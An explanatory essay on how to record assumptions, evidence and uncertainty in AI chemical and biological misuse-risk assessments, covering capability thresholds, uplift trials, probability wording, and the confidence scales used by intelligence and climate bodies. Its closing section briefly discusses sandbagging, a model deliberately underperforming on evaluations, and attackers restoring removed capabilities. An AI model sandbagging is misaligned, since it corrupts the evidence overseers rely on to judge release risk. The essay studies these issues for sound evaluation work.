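# Documenting assumptions, evidence and risk-factor weightings in AI biosecurity assessments without false precision

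## What does an AI biosecurity assessment judge, and what is its record for?

An AI biosecurity assessment is a judgement of how far an AI model could help someone misuse biology or chemistry. Companies that build large general-purpose models make these assessments before release, sometimes with help from government institutes and outside testers. They estimate *CB misuse risk*, the risk that someone uses an AI model to help make, obtain or use a chemical or biological weapon. They cannot test for this directly, because no responsible test would produce a weapon, so they rely on safe substitutes, expert opinion and assumptions about the people who might misuse the model. The *assessment record* is the written file, internal or public, that explains how they reached their judgement from this material.

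In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two reasons for prioritizing biological risk in models that were not built for biology. A biological attack could spread far beyond its first target, and progress in biotechnology has lowered some of the material obstacles that used to protect everyone by default. Every safety framework that a leading developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Anthropic considers this risk a low-probability, high-impact scenario, and says its staff debate how large it is and how well anyone can estimate it.

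### From test result to decision

Most of these assessments judge *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they already have. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. An uplift claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the people, the task and the resources they have without the model.

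Two judgements come between testing a model and deciding whether to release it. Assessors first use a set of test results, such as scores, to form a capability judgement about whether the model can carry out a dangerous task or help a person do it. They then consider safeguards, access and likely users to form a risk judgement. Finally, somebody decides whether to release the model and with what protections.

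The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes three main kinds of test. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked automatically, that lets developers compare models. In *expert red-teaming*, specialists play the attacker and probe the model interactively, which also shows how well its safeguards hold. A *controlled uplift study* gives one group of people the model and another only ordinary resources such as internet search, then compares their results. According to the Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), benchmarks are quick but often give an incomplete picture, while the methods that involve people take longer and produce evidence closer to real conditions.

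Much of this testing uses *proxy tasks*, safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. It also depends on *elicitation*, testers' efforts to get a model's best performance, so a low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. Performance on a proxy can differ greatly from performance on the real task. In Anthropic's trials, people with Claude wrote much better plans on paper than people with only the internet. An earlier laboratory pilot found no sign of uplift, but it had only eight participants, used simple procedures, and was too small to be conclusive.

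Developers commonly use one of three arguments to get from results to a capability judgement, and each relies on a different assumption. A *relative capability assessment* compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already cleared. If the new model does consistently worse on the same biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. This requires few resources, but any mistake in the older judgement carries over to the new one. A *bottleneck assessment* tests whether the model can remove an obstacle that experts think holds attackers back, such as a lack of practical laboratory skill. This depends on the experts having picked a real obstacle. In a *threat simulation*, novices work through a safe imitation of a long stretch of the process, some with the model and some without. Assessors don't have to identify which obstacle matters, but they need a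 realistic imitation and enough participants to detect a difference. The Forum considers a relative capability assessment usually sufficient for models well behind the leading ones.

A model can have strong capabilities and still receive a low risk rating. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) described Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, as having high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 as having noticeably less. Anthropic gave a single rating for both models, putting the risk from already known types of weapon at "very low but not negligible", with much stronger protections on Opus 4.6.

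*Risk factors* are features that raise or lower the risk, such as capability, ease of access or the number of capable actors. Several of them lie outside the model. No benchmark measures how many people want a biological weapon, so assessors depend on sources such as the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites that assessment for the view that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological programmes.

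The February rating for novel weapons was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". "Low risk" rests on a *likelihood*, which is how probable the assessor thinks an outcome is. "Substantial uncertainty" refers to *confidence*, which is how good the evidence for that likelihood is and how easily new evidence could change the estimate. A reader who sees only "low risk" can't tell whether it is a guess or a well-supported finding.

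The release decision also considers matters outside the risk judgement, chiefly the benefits of release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily sign off. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk* (the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers other developers' models already create), the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it. A record that doesn't make clear how heavily the case depends on marginal risk could therefore send the decision to the wrong people.

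Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, covers most of this in a few lines. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic then released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

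The record has to preserve the original wording of such a statement. A finding, a working assumption and a failure to rule something out can all lead to much the same safeguards, and someone who later sees only the safeguards cannot tell which of them lay behind the decision. Anthropic made a finding when it *judged* that this model had the lower of the two capabilities. It made a working assumption when it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 while "treating it as having" that capability. In 2025 it put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because, as it explained, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

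### The thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Developers could instead set thresholds for risk itself or for the computing power used in training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* presents capability as a compromise because it is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power.

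The Forum compared the frameworks of six member companies as they stood in May 2025 and found that they shared one threshold, with slight variations. A model crosses this *novice-uplift threshold* if it gives people with little scientific expertise significant help in obtaining, making or using a biological weapon, beyond what other resources offer. Anthropic's version, labelled CB-1 in its system cards, also covers chemical weapons. Its second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and much better-equipped people; Anthropic (2026) reworded it in May. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical.

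| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What they could then do | Comparison stated in the threshold | Wording as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Design and deploy a novel weapon, work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | July 2026 |
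| OpenAI, High | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | May 2025 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert; or nobody, if the model works alone through attached equipment | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or, with no human involved, complete the making of a regulated or novel one | None | May 2025 |
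| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Cause a mass-casualty event, with substantially greater ability than before | None | May 2025 |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches Critical. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. Both levels were in use that August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

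The assessor has to fill two gaps in these wordings. One is the baseline against which a model's help is measured. A new model that helps a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did, but hardly more than a rival model anyone can already use, may cross a threshold with a fixed baseline and stay below one whose baseline is updated over time. The Frontier Model Forum sees merit in a fixed year, because otherwise each new model looks harmless compared with the last while absolute capabilities rise, but it doubts that any fixed year will remain suitable for long. Anthropic's 2025 wording for novices specified 2023-level online resources as the baseline and assumed funding and up to a year of effort. The current CB-1 wording names no baseline, so the assessor has to choose one and state it.

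The other gap is how to interpret words like "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement here and that this makes comparison between companies hard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more specifically that the High threshold leaves it unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, a range of four orders of magnitude. Two careful teams could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

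Crossing the threshold would not show that an attack was likely either, because a novice who has the information may still lack the necessary materials and laboratory. The Forum therefore wants the threshold to serve mainly as a trigger for closer assessment or stronger safeguards.

### The documents and their readers

An assessment may produce three kinds of document. The internal record is the fullest and includes test details, dissenting comments and sensitive findings. The *model report*, which developers also call a system card or model card, is the public document on one model's tests and risks, normally released with the model. A company-wide risk report covers all of a developer's activities at a given date.

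Anthropic published the first such report under its current policy in February 2026. It went beyond the company's model reports by covering models that Anthropic ran only internally, examining security and safeguards alongside capabilities, and giving an overall rating for each category of risk. The policy calls for a new report every three to six months, with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August edition came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, the maximum gap allowed. For a model released in September, a reader would need that model's own report.

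Public and internal versions differ because some details would help an attacker, and others are trade secrets or subject to legal limits. In its policy, Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. The policy also includes a good test for excessive redaction. A public version has lost too much if someone who reads only that version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions".

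What a record must contain depends on who will use it. A benchmark score alone is of little use to decision-makers or their advisers. Decision-makers need the conclusion, the confidence behind it, and some account of how the risk would change under different safeguards. At OpenAI, that account passes through the Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal leaders that recommends the level and type of safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with internal feedback on it, so they can see where colleagues thought it was weak.

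A later assessor, perhaps a colleague judging a stronger model six months on, needs more detail: which version the team tested, how hard it tried to elicit the capability, what baseline it used and why it found the evidence sufficient. This assessor will often judge the new model by comparing it with the old one. If the first team cleared its model on a weak argument and recorded only the clearance, the second team will rely on that clearance without seeing the weakness.

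Outside reviewers need to see the argument behind an assessment's conclusion. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, traced most of the CB-2 conclusion to red-teaming in which the model failed to supply good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. It could do so because Anthropic had published enough to show which evidence the conclusion depended on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by an organisation that evaluates AI models, dealt with a different part of Anthropic's February report, on the automation of AI research. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but thought the overall argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR could notice this gap only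 because it could see the steps of the argument.

### Model M

Model M is a fictional general-purpose language model that its developer plans to offer in two ways. Anyone can sign up for the public service, where filters block detailed requests in dangerous areas of biology and chemistry. A vetted-researcher programme gives approved scientists the same model with fewer filters, so that they can do legitimate work the filters would interrupt. Each is a *deployment context*, a setting with its own rules on who has access, which safeguards run, which tools the model can use and what the developer logs. Similarly, Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and the same underlying model, as Claude Mythos 5.1, to vetted users with some safeguards relaxed.

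The developer of Model M is assessing it against the novice-uplift threshold. The record might open like this.

In this fictional example, with all details and numbers invented, a team opens its record for an assessment of Model M. The team will judge whether Model M gives people with a basic technical background significant help in making, obtaining or using a known chemical or biological weapon, compared with internet search plus the AI models that were free to the public on 1 January 2026. "Significant" means a rise of at least 15 percentage points in novices' success on the agreed proxy tasks. The team settled on 15 by discussion and has no study that favours it over 10 or 20. It is assessing release candidate 4, with safeguards off for capability tests and on for safeguard tests. The model could be released in two contexts: a public service with about 3 million expected users and full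 filters, and a vetted-researcher programme with about 400 approved users and reduced filters. The chief executive will decide whether to open either context, or both, on 1 June. The team has not yet made a judgement.

The entry defines the comparison and the meaning of "significant" before there are any results, when nobody knows which choice would favour release. It also states that the figure of 15 is a convention. Both groups of users would get the same underlying model, so the capability question needs only one answer, but the risk question may need one for each group.

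## What is false precision, and is a range always more honest than a number?

False precision means stating a judgement more finely than the evidence or method can support. The team assessing Model M avoided it by recording that its 15-point threshold for "significant" uplift was a convention. If the team had written 14.6, readers would have assumed that the figure came from a calculation. The opposite fault is false vagueness, which means wording a judgement so loosely that no outcome could show it to be wrong. A team trying to avoid false precision can easily commit false vagueness by replacing a doubtful number with a vague word or a very wide range.

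### Numbers that claim too much

Surplus digits are the easiest form of false precision to spot. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model gives significant uplift at 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 8%. Their average is 4.6%, but reporting "4.6%" implies that the panel could tell 4.6% from 4.5%. Reporting "about 5%, with individual answers from 2% to 8%" avoids implying more precision than the panel had.

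In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent describes a chart matching words to odds that he and a colleague drew up in the early 1950s, when he sat on the board that produced US national intelligence estimates. Their first version had eleven steps. They replaced it with a five-step chart because their information was too inexact for such sharp distinctions, and because no reader could have recovered the exact odds from the words. Numbers are also easily separated from their caveats, for example when someone copies a score from a model report into a slide. Kent saw this risk when his office had to tabulate how a foreign power might divide its future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The office overprinted the tables in red with a warning never to use them without the cautionary text.

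False precision is harder to notice when it comes from arithmetic on scores that only rank. Suppose a team scores two deployment contexts from 1 to 5 for capability and for ease of access, then multiplies the scores. Context A gets 3 and 3, which makes 9. Context B gets 2 and 5, which makes 10, so B looks riskier. But the scores record only an order. A 4 is more than a 3, but nobody has established how much more. The team could equally have labelled its five levels 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. A would then get 4 and 4, which makes 16, and B would get 2 and 6, which makes 12. The ranking reverses even though the contexts are the same. Weighting the scores before combining them does not fix this.

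A single figure can also hide a disagreement about how the world works. Suppose half of a panel thinks novices fail because they lack information, which a model can supply, and puts the chance of significant uplift at 40%. The other half thinks they fail because they lack hands-on skill, and puts it at 4%. The average is 22%, which nobody on the panel believes. Asking more experts would not improve the estimate much, because the team needs to know which obstacle is real.

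Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) call this kind of doubt structural uncertainty and warn that experts tend to underestimate it. Their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, also warns that groups converge on a view and then become overconfident in it. It suggests that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. If an assessment record keeps those first answers, later readers can see whether the assessors held the same view or different ones before they settled on "22%".

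### Words that commit to nothing

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the estimate, what odds the board had in mind. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

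Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable, although the general who drafted the phrase had expected people to read it as "not too good" (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

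Vague phrases are attractive partly because they protect the writer. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence directive better known as ICD 203, forbids US intelligence analysts from avoiding difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. It also requires them to word those judgements clearly enough that someone can later check them. "The model may provide meaningful assistance in some circumstances" does not meet this requirement, because the same is true of any biology textbook.

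Sometimes, though, an assessor has no basis for giving odds. Kent reserved the word "possible" for important things that are neither certain nor impossible, but whose chances nobody can estimate. His rule was that it must never take a modifier, because "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" hint at odds without giving any. AI developers often write "We cannot rule it out", which can honestly serve the same purpose if they add that they have made no estimate. Anthropic's wording for Claude Opus 4, that it could no longer *confidently* rule out the capability, would break Kent's rule because readers have to guess how much confidence would have been enough.

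### Likelihood and confidence

Several organisations have tried to cure vagueness by fixing what each word means.

| Kent | ODNI | IPCC, from Mastrandrea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
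| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The same probability word can cover different odds. A 40% chance is "unlikely" for an American intelligence analyst but not for a climate scientist, so assessors who use such words have to state which scale they are using.

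None of the scales suits CB misuse risk well, because they are all coarse at the low probabilities where the answers are likely to fall. On the IPCC scale, annual chances of 1 in 200 and 1 in 10 million are both "exceptionally unlikely", and the ODNI scale doesn't go below 1%. A team that wants to distinguish such risks needs extra categories at the low end, probably one for each factor of ten.

All of these words express likelihood, so confidence needs a separate scale. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fair coin. Most people would give heads a 50% chance, with high confidence. Someone might also give 50% to a question they know nothing about, but with very low confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, since the phrase is a claim about odds.

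IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", which readers are not supposed to convert into a probability. ODNI bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Its analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

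Even official reports have blurred likelihood and confidence. The American intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a glossary of likelihood terms but, as Friedman and colleagues point out, used none of them in its key judgements. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had "high confidence" that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader cannot tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable or the evidence thinner. According to the National Intelligence University, the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes also used confidence language without explaining it.

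The two standards differ on what to do when the evidence is poor. An American analyst can give a likelihood while stating low confidence in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues instead match the form of a statement to the state of knowledge. When scientists poorly understand a quantity or cannot measure it, authors describe the evidence and agreement and assign no confidence level. As knowledge improves, they may state a direction, then an order of magnitude, then a range. They should state a probability or a full distribution only when their confidence is high or very high.

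Different parts of an AI model's assessment can justify different levels of precision. Novices' success on a proxy task is measurable, so a range is reasonable. The number of people who would try to misuse the model can barely be estimated, and a single percentage for the whole risk would hide this difference.

### What readers take the words to mean

Defining a word does not ensure that readers will use that definition. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the writers intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, when the IPCC meant more than 90%. Among volunteers who saw only the words, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

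Some of those volunteers could open the IPCC's table of meanings with one click, but this helped only slightly. For "very unlikely", 7.5% of those with the table gave a range wholly inside the official one, compared with 4.6% of those without it. Printing the numbers beside each word worked better. The share of estimates outside the official ranges fell from 53% to 41%, and the medians for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" moved apart to 24% and 17%.

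A larger study, which Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarizes, collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. These are the shares of estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning:

| Term | IPCC meaning | Words alone | Words with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 38% | 48% |
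| Very likely | Over 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, readers interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than intended. If the same holds for biosecurity, readers of "very unlikely" will think the risk is larger than the assessors meant. Giving readers the numbers is only a partial remedy, because most estimates fell outside the official range even when readers could see the numbers. The participants were members of the public reading about climate, and a safety committee might do better, although Kent's professional colleagues did not.

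A 30% chance of something grave deserves attention, but Kent noticed that calling it "improbable" sounds like a dismissal. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) argues against the IPCC's preference for "unlikely" over positive phrases such as "a small probability". "A small probability, about 1 in 50" keeps the reader's attention on what might happen.

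Budescu and colleagues also recommend defining the event before attaching a probability to it. In "Model M is unlikely to give significant uplift", both "unlikely" and "significant" are unclear. Adding a number beside "unlikely" clarifies only that word, but Model M's team had defined "significant" in advance.

### Writing down where a number came from

A reader given a likelihood and a confidence level still does not know where the figure came from. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed a notation for this in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). They called it NUSAP, after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are standard in laboratory reports. *Assessment* is a judgement of how reliable the figure is, including any likely bias. *Pedigree* describes how the figure was produced, usually through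 scores from 0 to 4 on questions such as how well the thing measured represents the thing of interest.

Here is a fictional entry for Model M. In a trial with 120 novices, 21 of the 60 who had Model M succeeded at the agreed proxy tasks, compared with 15 of the 60 who had only the baseline resources.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 10 |
| Unit | Percentage points of difference in novices' success on the agreed proxy tasks, Model M against the baseline |
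| Spread | −6 to 26 (95% interval, covering chance variation between participants only) |
| Assessment | Direction plausible, size unreliable; probably somewhat low, because participants had one hour of practice with the model |
| Pedigree | Closeness of proxy: 1 of 4 (written tasks stand in for laboratory work). Data: 3 of 4 (direct measurement, small sample). Method: 3 of 4 (random assignment, markers unaware of group). Validation: 0 of 4 (no independent check) |

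The interval doesn't account for the gap between writing a plan and carrying it out. A trial ten times as large would narrow the interval to about a third of its width, but the proxy score would still be 1. The pedigree scores are ranks, so averaging them into "1.75 out of 4" would repeat the faulty arithmetic.

The team can now write its judgement in two sentences, as ODNI would require. Model M is unlikely (20–40%) to raise novices' success on these tasks by 15 points or more. The team has low confidence in this estimate because it depends on one small trial in which participants had little practice.

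### Should a belief be a number or a range?

Some philosophers think that a single number misrepresents thin evidence, however carefully someone annotates the number. They defend imprecise *credences* (degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1), holding that the evidence sometimes warrants only a range. Defenders of sharp credences hold instead that a rational person has one number for each claim.

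The starting point is John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which compares two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but more evidence supports that figure for the first urn. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the *weight* of the argument. New relevant evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

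Keynes's urns do not by themselves refute sharp credences. Suppose you draw five white balls in a row from each urn, replacing each ball before the next draw. Your probability of white stays at one half for the first urn. For the second, it rises to six sevenths if you began by treating every proportion as equally likely. A defender of sharp credences can therefore say that the weight of evidence is reflected in how far new evidence would move a number, so no range is necessary. The confidence recorded in an assessment conveys much the same information.

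James Joyce, in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), objects that the even spread over proportions is itself a claim without evidence. He imagines a factory that can make coins of any bias, and a coin from it about which you know nothing more. If you treat every bias as equally likely, you must put the chance of 25 heads or fewer in 100 tosses at about 26%, which is a definite opinion about a coin you have never seen. Joyce would instead represent your state of mind with a set of probability functions, like a committee whose members each hold a precise view. You believe only what all the members agree on, and where they differ you have a range.

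Adam Elga replied to this tradition in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) with a pair of bets on a claim H. You know that someone will offer you both bets, one right after the other, and that you will learn nothing about H in between.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. A person who has a sharp credence *p* and cares only about expected money will never refuse both, because at least one bet has a positive expected value whatever *p* is. Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average, which is positive whenever *p* is below 0.6. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.4.

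Now suppose your credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Neither bet is clearly good, so a permissive rule lets you refuse A and then B, and miss a guaranteed gain. Elga argues that no rule for imprecise credences avoids this acceptably. A rule could forbid refusing B after refusing A, but it seems odd for a bet that is no longer available to affect your choice, when someone with the same beliefs and money who was never offered A may refuse B. A rule could instead use the midpoint of the range, 0.45, which recommends taking both bets. But you would then bet exactly like someone with a sharp credence of 0.45, so the range appears to have no effect on your choices.

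Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele answer in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. Someone who knows that both offers are coming can treat them as a single choice among four plans, and refusing both is worse than accepting both whether or not H is true. Whether that person has a reason to keep to the plan once bet A is no longer on offer is still disputed. The objection that a range adds nothing seems weaker. Two people may both act on 0.45 today and still differ in what would change their minds, and an organisation needs to know about that difference when deciding whether to pay for more testing.

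Elga's bets point to a practical danger in recording a range, because different decisions can then rely on different values. Suppose a developer records a 1% to 30% chance that a model provides significant uplift. In March it declines to pay for stronger filters because the chance may be only 1%. In April it refuses access to vetted researchers because the chance may be 30%. Each refusal sounds cautious, but perhaps no single figure in the range would justify both. Recording the value used for each decision would expose the inconsistency.

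A range can be dishonest in other ways. Its endpoints can be as falsely precise as a bad point estimate, as in "0.37% to 11.2%". If half a panel says 4% and the other half says 40%, reporting "4% to 40%" suggests that 20% is a reasonable middle view, although nobody holds it. The record should give both figures and the reason for the split. A range of nearly 0 to nearly 100% excludes almost nothing and is false vagueness expressed in numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors who give a range to explain what sets its outer limits and, where appropriate, how likely values beyond them are. A range without that information may well be less honest than a single number whose basis is clear.

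### What rounding costs

People who prefer words or broad categories often argue that finer numbers add nothing in matters of judgement. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people, who answered 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date or whether China's growth would pass a given rate. The researchers grouped the forecasters' percentages into broader categories that matched common ways of expressing uncertainty, then compared the accuracy of these coarser forecasts with that of the originals. They used two categories for phrases such as "we judge", three for confidence levels used as if they were probabilities, and seven for scales of words.

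Grouping forecasts into broader categories consistently made them less accurate, including when the categories matched the words American analysts are told to use. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring method, and a broad range of forecasters could make useful fine distinctions. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, conceded to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but said that words and scales with too few categories lose information, most of all from the best forecasters.

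It is doubtful how far this result extends to CB misuse risk. The study could show that fine distinctions improved accuracy on average because every question was precise enough for a judge to record the answer, and all of them had answers within a few years. Nobody can run that check on a catastrophe that may never have happened. If the annual probability of an attack were 0.1%, the probability of ten years without one would be 99%. At 0.5% a year, it would be 95%, so a decade without an attack would barely help distinguish the two estimates. The forecasters were also predicting kinds of event with plenty of precedents, such as elections. Estimates of how much AI helps a novice attacker depend far more on structural assumptions that might be entirely wrong.

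Broad categories also work poorly for rare events. On a scale of seven equal steps, the lowest covers everything from 0 to about 14%, so two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred could choose the same label. A range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, on the assumption that laboratory skill remains the main obstacle" gives the order of magnitude without adding a digit that nobody can check.

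Many smaller questions in an assessment do resemble the ones in the study, such as whether a repeat of the Model M trial will find a difference of at least 15 points, or whether outside testers will get past the filters within a month. Each will soon have a clear answer, so the team can record an unrounded probability, such as 25% or 60%, and use a few dozen such questions to check how accurate its probabilities are.

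## Which assumptions should be written down, and in what form?

Every assessment of CB misuse risk depends on dozens of assumptions, and nobody could list them all. Many are trivial, such as the assumption that the test software recorded the scores correctly. The few that would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong belong in the record. For example, an estimate that assumes laboratory skill remains the main obstacle is worth little if that assumption is wrong.

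### Finding the load-bearing assumptions

RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for finding important assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, count an assumption as important only if its negation would significantly change an organisation's plans. The Army assumed it would fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing for this. But its operations would have been the same if it had fought alone, so the assumption was not important in this sense. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because its doctrine relied on them. Dewar later called such assumptions *load-bearing*. In an assessment record, a load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would change the conclusion.

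Some load-bearing assumptions are quite safe. Dewar, in a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of dinner on a restaurant's patio. The plan depends on good weather and on the guest turning up, which is close to certain for a spouse's birthday but much less so for a first date. A morning forecast of rain is a *signpost*, an event or threshold showing that an assumption has failed or is dangerously weak. The host can reserve a table to make one assumption more secure, and ask to borrow a neighbour's car in case another fails. The host may also overlook some assumptions, such as that the guest eats seafood.

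Unnoticed assumptions are often the ones that matter. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a draft Army doctrine, 15 of them explicit. Among the examples they published, only the implicit ones were arguably important. A long-held judgement can also start to look like a fact. US military doctrine, as quoted in Marshall's *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (2011), separates facts, which are known to be true, from assumptions. Dewar and colleagues use a stricter rule. They treat "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption because the number was measured indirectly, even though the claim sounds like a fact. The stricter rule suits biosecurity better, because "novices fail at the laboratory bench" sounds just as factual.

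Intelligence analysts do a similar exercise, the *key assumptions check*, in which they state and question the assumptions that guide their interpretation. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends techniques of this kind for coping with ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), MacEachin, a senior CIA manager, called the assumptions under an argument "linchpins" and wanted analysts to spell them out. RAND's method is mainly for finding assumptions that future events could break, while a key assumptions check tests whether the current judgement is already mistaken. A CB assessment needs both, since a model may already be hiding its abilities and a rival's model may disappear next year.

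### Did the tests reach the model's real ability?

Some developers say how hard testers should try to elicit a model's best performance. OpenAI aims to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", and Microsoft wants testers to allow for the resources attackers would have. Zhang (2026) collects these statements in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and argues that nobody can check them unless the developer says who the attackers are.

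The number of attempts is a simple example. If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Zhang asks which number of attempts matches the time and money a real attacker has. It also matters whether the attacker could tell the few good answers from the many bad ones.

Anthropic's February report contains two more assumptions of this kind. The company had removed some training data to weaken dangerous capabilities in Claude Opus 4.6, and it conceded that a sophisticated attacker with a copy of the model might restore those capabilities through further training. It had also not repeated a planning trial with Opus 4.6, so it reported the results from the older Claude Opus 4. Those results are useful as a minimum if the newer model is at least as capable at the same task.

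A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In February Anthropic said it did not believe that Opus 4.6 was deceptive enough to invalidate the company's evidence. It made this claim under the heading of sabotage, but the biology results depend on it too. The August edition was more explicit about such dependencies in its section on misalignment, which covers models that act against their developers' intentions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, that section numbers its claims and acknowledges that many of them would fail if Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, were false. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the chemical and biological section as less formalized.

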